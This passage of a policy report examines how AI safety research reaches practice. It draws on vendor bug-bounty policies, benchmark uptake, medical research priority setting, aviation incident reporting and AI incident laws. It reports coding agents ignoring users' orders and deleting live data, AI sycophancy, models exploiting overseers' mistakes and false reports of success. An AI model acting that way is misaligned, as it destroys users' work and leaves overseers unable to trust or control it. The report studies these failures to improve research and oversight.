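| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
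| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies that excluded a problem mostly argued that the behaviour was expected or that nobody had shown it to have much impact. OpenAI also says in its policy that flaws in a model aren't separate bugs that it can fix directly.

Piao and colleagues conclude that vendors' policies may lag behind research. Researchers published the first academic model-extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Vendors seem to have responded faster to prompt injection. Research on similar attacks dates from 2019, and Piao and colleagues found that the software company Asana accepted reports of prompt injection in 2020. That date is doubtful, because they give it as both March and June, and they also say that people began to discuss the attack widely only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If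 the true date were 2023, the lag would be four years, still much shorter than the seven years for model extraction.

Content safety problems (discrimination, toxic output and misinformation) make up 41% of the incidents in their data, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of them. The two percentages cover different sets of companies. The incidents involve 47 vendors, with OpenAI accounting for about a fifth of the mentions, while the 5% is a share of all 264 vendors, including the 96 with no reporting channel for anything. That 5% is about 13 companies, or roughly a quarter of the 48 that mention AI problems at all.

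A bug bounty is also an awkward way to handle content safety, because engineers can't fix a model's tendency to state falsehoods the way they can close a hole that exposes customer data. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these problems through a separate channel, though they don't argue that vendors should pay for the reports. Eight companies, including OpenAI, already take some AI reports through such a channel.

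The study warns that its comparison with research and incidents is less precise than the rest of its results, partly because of the biases in both sources described earlier. More importantly, a company may accept reports of AI flaws under its general rules or deal with the flaws through private testing, so the delay "is not necessarily an oversight by vendors". Cursor's policy, for example, doesn't mention AI flaws, yet the company has patched one that let attackers run their own code through its agent. The 18% figure is therefore good evidence of how many companies tell researchers what to report, but not of how many use the research.

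### Why published tests fit products poorly

Sometimes companies know about a published test and have good reasons not to use it. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. They recruited mainly through their own contacts, and five people are too few to establish how common any view is. But the interviewees can explain how a benchmark ends up unused, and some had worked in both universities and companies.

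The industry participants didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, which they could adapt as the product changed.

One difficulty with benchmarks is that people disagree about what is harmful. A developer working on mental health held repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree. Another developer saw disagreement as part of what they were studying, since a stereotype in one country may mean nothing in another. If so, a benchmark with one correct answer per question will suit only some products.

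Harms also change after a benchmark is published. One participant mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older test would miss. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can also end up in training data, so a model may pass them without being any safer elsewhere. The same participant gives each of his datasets an estimated expiry date.

He was the only one of the five who regularly updated a benchmark. The others cited the cost or saw too little reason to do it. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never really knew whether any developer had adopted it. Researchers who hear nothing from companies have little reason to update a benchmark, which then becomes outdated and of little use to those companies. Studies of real users could supply better evidence, but *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui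 et al., 2026) found that researchers who want to run them often lack time, money and participants.

Internal tests aren't necessarily better than public ones. OpenAI had user feedback and expert testers in April 2025, but a two-year-old public test of flattery might still have revealed something that its own checks didn't.

### Whether people know the research

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain terms. A third had never heard of the AI alignment problem or knew it only by name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight and 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, when it is the share who knew it well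 or fairly well.

Not recognising a term is weak evidence that someone doesn't use the idea. In the survey, 43% of the experts were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, the principle of training a model to make as few errors as possible on its training data. Many of them surely train models that way without using the name. Similarly, an engineer who has one model check another's work may never have heard of scalable oversight.

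The sample also represents practitioners poorly. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. If the total was 86, which fits those percentages better than 111, only about 14 respondents came from industry. A survey of uptake should ask people in industry what they did, for example whether they tested their last release for sycophancy and whether a bad result could have delayed it.

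### What gets in the way

The broadest evidence on obstacles comes from responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety and so only partly overlaps with alignment. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work in companies.

Uptake has improved. In early studies, many participants had never heard of the tools researchers showed them, but since 2023 many have reported using such tools in their daily work. Most of these studies had different participants, so some of the change could come from who took part. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too described a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

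More than 120 of the 161 studies report that practitioners lack knowledge or training. Some practitioners misuse the tools as a result. In one study, practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. An analyst who only checked whether the company used the toolkit would have counted this as a success.

A similar number of studies report a lack of organisational support. Staff often have to fit their evaluations into a product team's schedule, which leaves time only for superficial checks, and managers tend to resist work that would cost money or delay a launch. These problems are worse at startups than at large companies.

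More than 100 studies found that the guidance and tools were too general for the job. Many tools evaluate a model's individual outputs, but people who build chatbots want to evaluate whole conversations. OpenAI made a similar criticism of its own work in its first account of the GPT-4o update, saying it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

These counts measure how often researchers reported an obstacle, not how much research goes unused because of it. Most of the studies rely on interviews, and people may find it easier to blame a deadline than to admit they didn't understand a tool. Few of the studies deal with generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the obstacles may differ.

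Practitioners also said that managers supported the work more when customers asked for it or a new regulation was coming, and that teams wanted tools that fit into their existing development process. The right remedy depends on the obstacle. Teaching OpenAI's staff what sycophancy is would have done little in April 2025, because they already knew, but a test whose result could delay the launch might have helped a great deal.

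## Setting research priorities together with those who face the failures

Practitioners can also help decide what gets researched. In British medicine, they do this through the James Lind Alliance's priority-setting partnerships. The Alliance has overseen about 180 partnerships since 2004, and each normally ends by publishing a list of its top ten research priorities. These are the lists that Crowe and colleagues compared with registered trials. The procedure is cheap and well established, but there is surprisingly little evidence that it changes what researchers study.

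### How a partnership works

The James Lind Alliance (2021) sets out the method in a guidebook. Sloane, Waterfield and colleagues (2026), in *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, give the numbers for each step of one partnership, which took ten months:

| Step | What happens | Children's emergency care, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering group | Patients, carers and clinicians set the scope, with an independent adviser in the chair | 4 parents, 15 clinicians and 1 researcher |
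| Open survey | People with relevant experience submit questions in their own words | 338 people sent 655 questions |
| Sorting | The team removes questions outside the scope and merges similar ones | 145 removed, the rest merged into 70 |
| Evidence check | The team removes questions that research has already answered | 3 removed, and further merging left 46 |
| Interim ranking | A second survey produces a shortlist | 542 people chose their top ten, and 18 questions went forward |
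| Final workshop | Small mixed groups discuss the shortlist and agree on an order | 12 parents and carers and 15 professionals met online over two half-days |
| Publication | The partnership publishes the top ten and takes it to funders | Published in 2026 |

In the evidence check, a question normally counts as unanswered if no reliable, up-to-date systematic review (a structured summary of all the studies on a subject) covers it, or if such a review finds the answer is still uncertain.

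Among the people who completed the second survey, professionals outnumbered patients and relatives 398 to 144. To keep the professionals from outvoting the others, Sloane and colleagues ranked each group's choices separately, then averaged the two rankings.

Drug companies and other businesses with a stake in the result can't vote, and neither can researchers who aren't also clinicians, patients or carers. The Alliance excludes these groups from voting because it believes they already have plenty of influence over research. Researchers may still sit on the steering group and advise, and those who currently treat patients may vote if they declare their interests. Some partnerships have let commercial providers, such as high-street pharmacists, join the steering group without a vote.

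The James Lind Alliance's guidebook allows 12 to 18 months for a priority setting partnership. Drury, Brown and colleagues (2025) report an average cost of £60,000–£80,000 in *Reflections on the James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*. Their own partnership, on congenital heart disease, spent £42,000 on staff, £8,500 on two workshops and £10,000 on travel and payments to patients and parents. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder, pays for the Alliance's central team but not for individual partnerships, which have to find funding from a charity, an institution or a donor.

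### Published lists and changed research

Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) knew of no formal audit of how many top-ten questions had received funding. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*, they interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships. Researchers said that a place in a top ten helped them argue for a study they already planned, or encouraged them to keep applying for funding. Nobody reported that a researcher had changed plans to take up a priority, or had dropped a project because it wasn't on a list.

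Only a few interviewees were researchers who had worked from a list, so this doesn't prove lists never change research plans. But Crowe had co-chaired the Alliance, and both interviewers had long experience supporting partnerships, so they had no obvious reason to play down its influence. If researchers mostly use lists to justify existing plans, a funded study on a listed subject is weak evidence that the list worked.

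The partnerships' results varied widely. One on hearing loss counted nine funded projects that addressed its priorities. One on Lyme disease, whose treatment is bitterly contested, couldn't recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group, and seven years later no British research had addressed its priorities. The leader of a partnership on cellulitis, a skin infection, thought it had lost momentum because the condition had no charity. The same person had led one on eczema, which had the support of a patient society.

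Staley and colleagues found that priorities seemed more likely to become funded studies when the partners had committed to follow-up work. A charity that led a partnership and also funded research could write the priorities into its own strategy. Even when money was available, some calls for proposals on listed priorities drew a poor response, apparently because researchers lacked the skills or the interest. One funder wrote its call without talking to the partnership, and worded it so badly that nobody could design a study to answer it.

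NIHR now has a rolling call for studies that address the Alliance's priorities. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)* describes a round on four palliative-care priorities from a 2025 update, including how to help people die well at home. A similar call, for research to fill gaps in clinical guidelines, gives some idea of what a standing commitment can fund. NICE, which writes the guidelines, reports that NIHR received 80 applications and commissioned 16 studies worth £29 million, although some of those studies might have found funding anyway.

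Descriptions of a priority-setting project's success can be vague. In 2017 a partnership published research priorities for emergency medicine. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Research Priorities* page says that funded studies have addressed "some" of them. St Emlyn's *James Lind Partnership in EM update*, a blog post by people who helped with the project, says that "many of the higher scoring priorities" now have funding. Both could be true, since a question can have funding and no answer, but counts of the funded and answered questions would be more useful.

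An auditor could test whether priority lists affect what gets studied by comparing questions that just made a top ten with questions that just missed it. Partnerships publish their shortlists as well as their top tens, and the questions ranked ninth and twelfth probably don't differ much in importance. If the ninth-ranked questions attract many more new studies than the twelfth-ranked ones, the list is probably the reason. A single partnership has too few questions for this comparison, but the auditor could get enough by pooling questions from 180 partnerships.

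A before-and-after comparison is simpler. *Iran's research prioritization* compares the share of clinical trials that matched national priorities among those started in 2004–2008 and those started in 2009–2013, the period the priorities were for. The comparison has to use shares because the number of registered trials rose from 722 to 4,324, so almost any subject would have gained some. This design can't rule out that a subject was already growing more popular before it became a priority.

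### Why children's emergency doctors could act on their list

The list with the most impressive record came not from the Alliance but from Paediatric Emergency Research in the UK and Ireland (PERUKI), a network of around 40 centres, which published 20 research priorities in 2015. It chose them through a Delphi survey, in which participants propose items and then rate the collected list in a later round. Only health professionals took part. According to Sloane (2024), each could submit up to 12 questions, and PERUKI's executive committee merged similar ones and removed those that research had already answered.

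Sloane and colleagues report that multi-centre studies have now addressed most of these priorities and helped to update national guidelines. One study tested the guidelines for children with rashes that don't fade under pressure, which can be a sign of a dangerous infection. Another compared two drugs for prolonged seizures. Sloane adds that PERUKI has been involved in winning more than £15 million in grants.

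PERUKI could act on its list because the people who chose the questions could also run the studies. Their departments treated the patients, and together they could recruit enough children with conditions that are rare at any single hospital. The network also existed before the list and continued after the survey, so somebody was still responsible for the priorities five years later. Other groups have since tried to build something similar. Drury and colleagues' partnership led to a research network for congenital heart disease, because centres in the UK and Ireland had rarely collaborated. *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders* (Garden, Espehana and colleagues, 2023) describes six research hubs that the charity Fifth Sense set up after a partnership on smell and taste disorders.

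But Sloane and colleagues acknowledge that the professionals who took part in PERUKI's 2015 vote may have had research agendas of their own. If they voted for studies they already wanted to run, most of the list would have been completed even if publishing it had changed nothing.

A subject that has been "addressed" can also still have open questions. *What are the initial research priorities for paediatric emergency medicine in India* lists PERUKI's top five subjects from 2015, which include major trauma, sepsis and asthma. All three are in the top ten again in 2024. The studies may have answered narrower questions within those subjects, but parents who ask how doctors can spot sepsis sooner still don't have a full answer.

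The 2024 list, which parents helped to write, also includes overcrowding, communication with families and care for children with special educational needs. A network of emergency departments can compare two seizure drugs much more easily than it can fix overcrowding. PERUKI might therefore complete less of the new list, even if that list better reflects what families need.

### What patients asked and what ended up on the list

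The pressure-ulcer partnership, which ran from 2009 to 2013, had more trouble turning experience into research questions. Pressure ulcers are wounds that develop where skin stays under pressure, mostly in people who can't easily move. *Exploring the challenge of health research priority setting in partnership* (Madden and Morley, 2016) includes a woman's account of her husband, who was paralysed by multiple sclerosis and had had ulcers for over eight years. She said they got worse whenever he went into respite care.

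A researcher turned her email into six possible questions, about subjects such as dressings, posture and pain relief, and asked whether these were what she wanted answered. She was interested, but she most wanted to know how to make the ulcer heal. The deterioration in respite care was recorded as a safeguarding concern. The researcher handled the exchange with a lot of care, but the partnership wanted questions about treatments that a randomised trial could answer, and people had written to it about their lives.

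Questions that weren't about treatments, mostly on causes and prognosis, never reached the ranking. The partnership put 220 of them on its website and asked for feedback on their use, but had received none by 2016. Similarly, Drury and colleagues told survey respondents not to ask about the causes of heart defects, but received 129 such questions, most of them from parents. The steering group left them out because it wanted priorities that could lead to clinical trials within a decade.

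Merging made the surviving questions vague. The partnership's top priority was "How effective is repositioning in the prevention of pressure ulcers?" It came from much more specific concerns, such as whether turning a patient every two hours works better than every four, whether that depends on the mattress, and how much sleep the patient's partner loses. NIHR's staff hoped that the steering group would narrow the question again. The group had no money left and didn't think it had a mandate to reinterpret what people had said, so it wanted researchers to narrow the question together with patients. Madden and Morley's group later tried to find out what had come of the discussions but couldn't.

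Vague priorities are easy to exploit or misread. Some of Staley and colleagues' interviewees worried that researchers would fit a favourite project under a broad heading. In work on young people's mental health, funders misread a question about parenting styles as one about parents with mental illness. Even people whose job is to classify priorities may struggle. Crocker, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, sorted 515 priorities from 51 partnerships and found it hard to get coders to agree consistently without discussion.

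One remedy is to keep patients and carers involved after the list is finished. When NIHR asked for a survey of how the health service manages continence in disabled children, parents pointed out that the survey would miss everything families did for themselves. The research team included this point in its application, and two of the parents became co-investigators.

The pressure-ulcer partnership also struggled to hear from the people most at risk, who are frail and elderly. Of the patients who ranked the questions, 93% lived at home and 59% were aged 40 to 64. The team visited care homes, where residents were happy to chat but mostly didn't want to do the ethics paperwork. The few at-risk residents it did interview had more pressing illnesses and found it too abstract to discuss an ulcer they might never get. At the final workshop, some patients and carers felt that certain professionals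 weren't listening to them.

Outreach doesn't always fix poor representation. Drury and colleagues translated their survey, distributed posters through mosques and community networks, and advertised it on a Muslim television channel. Of the 387 patients and relatives who replied, 17 identified as Asian and two as Black, and nobody filled in a translated version. Only speaking to families at clinic appointments seemed to help.

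### How alignment funders choose their subjects

Two large funding calls from 2025 relied on experts. The UK AI Security Institute opened one of them, the Alignment Project, in July with more than £15 million. The project's research agenda is organised largely by academic field, including complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and interpretability. This suits a fund that wants to attract specialists new to alignment, but an engineer whose agent disobeys instructions has no obvious place to look. Companies that develop and host models, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, took part as funders.

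Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million in February 2025 for technical research in 21 areas. Some of these areas are close to failures that users encounter. One covers models that exploit their human overseers' mistakes, which bears directly on false reports of success.

Neither call describes a stage at which end users, or engineers who build on other companies' models, proposed or ranked the topics. Experts are better placed to judge which problems are tractable, and they can argue for work on failures that haven't happened yet, but they are less well placed to know which current failures cause practitioners the most trouble. Asking practitioners through an £80,000 partnership would cost about 0.5% of a £15 million fund.

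### A partnership for coding agents

A first attempt should cover one kind of deployment. Coding agents are a good choice because they fail often and their failures are relatively well documented.

The voters should include end users, engineers who build products on top of models, safety and abuse teams, and people who lost data or service because of an agent they never used. Companies that develop models have a commercial interest in which failures look important, and they already direct large research teams, so the Alliance's rules would give them at most an advisory role. That would be a loss if it discouraged them from sharing what they know, because they hold the largest logs. Product engineers also work for businesses, but like clinicians they deal with the failures every day, and they could vote after declaring their interests. Alignment researchers who don't deploy anything could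 advise on what is feasible.

The organisers should rank each group's choices separately before combining them, or a few hundred engineers will outweigh everyone else. They should also recruit users when a failure happens, for example by showing a short invitation after someone undoes an agent's changes. This is the closest equivalent to approaching families in a clinic, and it would reach people who don't follow AI research.

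A single final workshop would be safer than giving each group its own top ten. Drury and colleagues made separate lists for children and adults, which protected four priorities specific to adults that might otherwise have lost out. But the move from children's to adult services, a major concern for families and clinicians, made neither list. Lemkin's failure could be left off both lists in the same way, because it involved both a model that disobeyed and a product that let the model reach live data.

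Clinical researchers often turn a concern into a research question by specifying a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. Lemkin's complaint that the agent ignored his orders could become the question of whether, in long coding sessions where the user has forbidden changes, repeating the order before every command leads to fewer forbidden changes than stating it once. The original complaint should stay attached to the question so that users can check whether the study still addresses what bothered them.

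Some complaints won't need research. Many people who wrote to the pressure-ulcer partnership believed that solutions existed but staff weren't using them. Complaints about shared databases would be similar, so the organisers should pass them to vendors instead of ranking them.

The evidence check would need the most adaptation. Results can go out of date when a new model appears, so the team should record which models each study tested and reopen a question if nobody has tested current models. Even ten months is a long time in this field, so re-ranking the existing questions every year, with room for new ones, would probably work better than forming a new partnership every decade.

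The care-home interviews suggest that ordinary users would be poor advocates for research on failures that no user has met, but the case for studying these failures early doesn't depend on their popularity. A funder could reserve part of its budget for a separate list, nominated by people who test models before release and have seen behaviour that users haven't. Medical charities already do something like this. None of those in Staley and colleagues' interviews funded only the Alliance's priorities, and one academic who had led a partnership pointed out that some basic science questions would never come up in one. The funder should set the split before the survey opens, so that neither side can change it after seeing the results.

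Before the priorities are set, at least one funder should commit a sum and a deadline, and promise to explain publicly why it hasn't funded the priorities that remain by then. The funder wouldn't need a seat on the steering group. The British Heart Foundation, the main British funder of heart research, declined one in Drury and colleagues' partnership because people might have seen a conflict of interest.

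The companies that take part should also make a commitment. Most alignment researchers have no access to the sessions in which agents fail, whereas PERUKI's members had patients to study. Companies could agree beforehand to provide suitably anonymised logs, or to run trials in their products, for the questions that reach the top ten. Without such logs or trials, researchers may try to answer users' questions by building another benchmark.

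## Using failure reports to steer research

American aviation collects failure reports continuously, whereas a priority-setting partnership asks people what has gone wrong, publishes a list and usually disbands. In the late 1990s, US airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators also began deciding together what to fix, and the risk of dying in an airline accident fell steeply over the next decade. Their method is a good model for turning failure reports into action, although much of what it produced was wider use of known remedies.

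### Why pilots report their own mistakes

A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway knows something useful about that airport but has a good reason to keep quiet, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots or suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in aviation weren't sharing information. To reassure them, the FAA had NASA collect the reports, since NASA doesn't punish pilots.

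The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a description of what happened, with their name and contact details on a separate strip of the form.
2. NASA looks for accidents and crimes, which the system doesn't protect, and passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached.
3. For any other report, NASA can contact the reporter with questions. It stamps the strip with the time, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy.
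4. NASA removes anything else that could identify the people involved. It alerts the FAA promptly to urgent hazards and publishes periodic findings.

The FAA promises not to seek reporters' identities or use their reports to punish them. If it learns of a violation in some other way, the pilot can use the receipt to prove they reported it. The FAA can still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported it within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has had no other violation in the past five years. This waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or incompetence.

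AOPA notes that pilots often file a report to get the waiver, so the system doesn't depend on public spirit. This incentive also makes the number of reports a poor measure of how often something happens, because pilots have more reason to report mistakes that put their licence at risk than hazards that don't.

The system has received over 1.5 million reports since April 1976, according to the flight-training site Boldmethod. The FAA uses them to support research on human factors, the study of how people perform and make mistakes when working with technology. Yet *Safer Skies Initiative Has Taken Initial Steps to Reduce Accident Rates* (2000), an evaluation by GAO, Congress's audit office, found little change in the fatal accident rate for large airlines over the same period. The rate fell to one per million departures or lower after jets arrived in the 1960s, then stayed fairly steady for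 three decades, including the system's first two. Collecting reports may have kept the rate from rising, but it wasn't enough to lower it.

### How the safety team chose what to fix

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission set a target of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years, and government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to pursue it. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the method in AeroSafety World (2007):

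1. The team listed the fatal accidents of 1987–1996, along with those that destroyed an aircraft without killing anyone, and assigned each to one type. It began with the three biggest killers: crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, losses of control, and accidents during approach and landing.
2. For each type, a group of experts reconstructed well-documented accidents step by step, noted everything that went wrong and proposed remedies. The first group studied ten crashes into the ground and came up with 106 possible remedies, each with a score for effectiveness.
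3. A second group judged whether each remedy was feasible. It considered the technology, the cost, the fit with daily operations, the time needed, the need for new regulations and whether the public would accept it.
4. Officials with authority to commit their organisations approved a manageable number of projects. Each project had a plan stating who would do what, by when and at what cost.

A permanent analysis group then compared projects across accident types. It gave every past accident a severity score and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. In outline:

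project's risk reduction = sum over past accidents of (severity × share of that accident's risk removed) ÷ total severity of all past accidents

Suppose the record contains three accidents with severities of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. An alarm that would have removed 80% of the risk of the first accident, and done nothing about the others, scores 0.8 ÷ 1.6, or 50%. A training course that would have cut the risk of all three by 20% scores 20%. The alarm ranks higher even though it helps with only one accident.

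Severity makes a big difference in aviation because many accidents wreck an aircraft without killing everyone aboard. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), which ranks accident types, counts 65 accidents as equivalent to 13.9 accidents that killed everyone aboard.

By October 2007, CAST had developed 65 projects and completed 40. It rejected expensive remedies that would have achieved little. CAST estimated that the plan would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year.

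### How much of the improvement the team caused

Published figures for the improvement differ. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, which would beat the target. Matthews's figure of 73% comes from the team's scoring method, so it partly reflects how well the team expected its projects to work. Crash counts are a better check, and Arkansas Online (2007) reported a 65% fall in fatal crashes over a decade.

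The team doesn't deserve all the credit for the improvement, whichever figure is right. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations. One of the most important remedies was an improved alarm that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Airlines had installed it in about 4,000 aircraft by the end of 1999, before the FAA required it and before CAST's implementation group issued its final report. The target's official baseline, 1994–96, overlapped with the run of crashes that prompted the target, so some improvement was likely anyway.

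However, the record before CAST suggests that the team made a difference. In the 1990s the FAA, Congress and the industry made over a thousand safety recommendations while the accident rate stayed fairly steady. GAO had checked 256 earlier recommendations to the FAA and found that the agency had completed only 64% of them. People already knew many of the remedies, and CAST got the organisations that could apply them to agree on which to apply first. It mostly closed what this report calls an uptake gap.

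A parallel effort for general aviation, which includes private planes and small charter flights, is the nearest thing to a comparison group. Flying's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?*, by a former FAA executive, reports that this effort used a similar process but saw no significant improvement in its fatal accident rate. The comparison is imperfect, partly because general aviation's target was 350 fatal accidents in 2007 and there had been only 354 in 1999, so meeting it required almost no improvement. General aviation also had worse data, and nobody can install an alarm in thousands of privately owned planes the way an airline can across its fleet. Still, the result suggests that a good method for ranking remedies achieves little unless the participants can carry them out.

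The effect on research was more limited. *Safer Skies*, published by ALPA, a pilots' union that belonged to CAST, credits much of CAST's success to a call for research projects that would support the 80% target. But GAO found that the groups made the fastest progress on problems that others had already studied. One group working on weather in general aviation found 11 earlier studies that recommended similar remedies. Work on loss of control, the largest cause of fatal airline accidents in the United States, didn't start until 17 months after the FAA announced the wider programme, partly because it might require original research.

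That delay was harmful, but it shows how failure reports can steer research. A team can match known remedies to the failures that cause the most harm, then research the serious failures that have no good remedy.

### When nobody acts on the reports

In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. FlightGlobal reported that investigators had found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, about 13 a day. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time.

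The NTSB, the government's accident investigator, says in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA neither analysed such data sufficiently nor acted on warnings from local controllers. The Army took little part in reporting systems and didn't monitor flight data from its helicopters near major airports. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to Congress (Homendy, 2026), lists the lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the safety issues.

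The choice of data also mattered. Broderick reports in *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* that one of the FAA's main risk-assessment tools found no near-collisions in Washington's airspace among more than 800 incidents over three years. The same airspace looked alarming in another data set. A reporting system needs someone who is required to review the reports and explain publicly why a recurring hazard remains.

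### Whether the method would work for AI

CAST relied on agreement about what had happened, protection for people who reported mistakes, shared data, and members who could act. The AI field already has some of these and could make progress on the others.

Agreement about causes is the hardest to copy. Government investigators establish the facts of an airline crash, but AI incident databases have no investigators. Even a full log may not be enough to establish the cause. When two experts labelled 100 failures from the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, they agreed on the cause in only 65% of cases. Some of the causes also restate the failure. For example, about three quarters of the broken constraints were attributed to "instruction-following failure".

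But CAST didn't need a deep theory of causes to get started. "Flew a working aircraft into the ground" describes what happened, and a team studying AI failures could agree just as easily that an agent destroyed live data. The team could then reconstruct ten well-documented cases, including those at Replit and PocketOS, and look for remedies at each step.

The time this process takes is a bigger problem. The work on crashes into the ground began in autumn 1997, and the final implementation report came out in June 2000. An AI company may replace a model several times in that period. A team could rerun its reconstructed incidents on every new model, as Wang and colleagues' replication of the Replit deletion makes possible. It could also favour remedies outside the model, such as separate databases, which remain in place when the model changes.

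Many AI failures are common enough that researchers can test a remedy directly. Aviation lacked this advantage for fatal airline accidents, which GAO warned were too rare to show whether any single remedy worked. If agents make forbidden changes in 5% of relevant sessions and a remedy halves that rate, a trial with about 900 sessions in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

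Protection from punishment would have to cover different people. A user who loses a database has little to fear from reporting it, but an engineer who switched off an approval step has more to lose, as does a company whose logs reveal a harmful product. A reporting system for AI could copy the neutral collector, the receipt and the lighter penalties for prompt reports of honest mistakes. But a regulator's promise wouldn't stop customers from suing or competitors from using the information in their advertising.

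AI lags furthest behind in sharing data. By 2018 the FAA's data-sharing programme drew on operators responsible for 99% of US airline flights. Analysts found that ground-proximity alarms sometimes went off when there was no danger, which was teaching pilots to ignore them. They worked out which conditions set off the false alarms, CAST adopted two changes, and reports of false alarms fell. Developers have much the same problem when they switch off a coding agent's approval step because it interrupts them too often. AI companies could study this in the same way, but each would see only its own customers, and may not examine even all of those. Strauss and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations covered people who used its app but not businesses that reached the model through their own software.

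The developers of leading models resemble airlines in their power to act, because there are few of them and each can change a product that millions of people use. The businesses that build on those models are more like private pilots. A team that wants quick results should therefore look for fixes that developers and large platforms can make the default, rather than rely on training thousands of small firms.

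### What AI companies have to report

The main legal duties cover only some AI systems and mostly severe events. The scope in this table follows Mengesha and colleagues:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | In force since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
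| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Original start date August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, to the state | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Starts in 2027 |

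The Replit deletion would probably have fallen outside all of these rules. It was a serious loss for one customer but far less than a catastrophe, and a general coding tool isn't normally a high-risk system under the EU's definition. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required or even encouraged AI-specific incident reports.

The reports also don't reach researchers in a useful form. Under the AI Act, they can trigger an investigation of a particular case, but they go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. SB 53 doesn't require the state to publish individual reports either, though it does provide for an anonymised annual summary from 2027. That could help researchers a little, but they won't learn much about everyday failures from a summary of a few extreme events.

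The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 so that different countries' reports would contain comparable information. It lists 29 items, seven of them mandatory for anyone who adopts it. Comparable reports would be much easier to combine, but the framework is of little use while adoption is voluntary.

Companies' own publications are currently more informative. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update led to new release tests, and Anthropic's account of its four security incidents described what went wrong in detail. The strongest example of a failure steering research comes from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which in October published its replays of Mythos 5's July 2026 attack. These examples show that research can follow an incident within a few months. But each organisation chose its own case and questions, and none of the laws, the OECD framework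 or the company reports contributes to a shared research agenda.

Building such an agenda requires a rule for turning reports into priorities. Mengesha and colleagues suggest tracking how many people are exposed to a harm and how often the harm occurs per exposure. If both are rising, the problem is urgent. If exposure is rising but the rate is falling, existing safeguards may be working and need watching. If fewer people are exposed but the rate is rising, those people need targeted protection. If neither is rising, the current approach may be enough.

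This is a sensible first sort, but it doesn't account for the size of the problem. For example, it would put chatbots' bad responses about self-harm in the second group, even though the estimated number of such responses rose from 2024 to 2025. A funder should look at the total number of failures as well as the trends.

### Giving researchers access to deployment data

Strauss and colleagues propose a more direct way to give researchers evidence. For high-risk uses, companies would provide statistics on events, traces of what a system did at each step, and records of the model's version, training methods and known limitations. The records would let researchers connect a failure to a particular model.

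Access would come in tiers. Verified academics could see limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies that shared data and researchers who investigated it would get legal protection (a "safe harbour") if they followed the rules.

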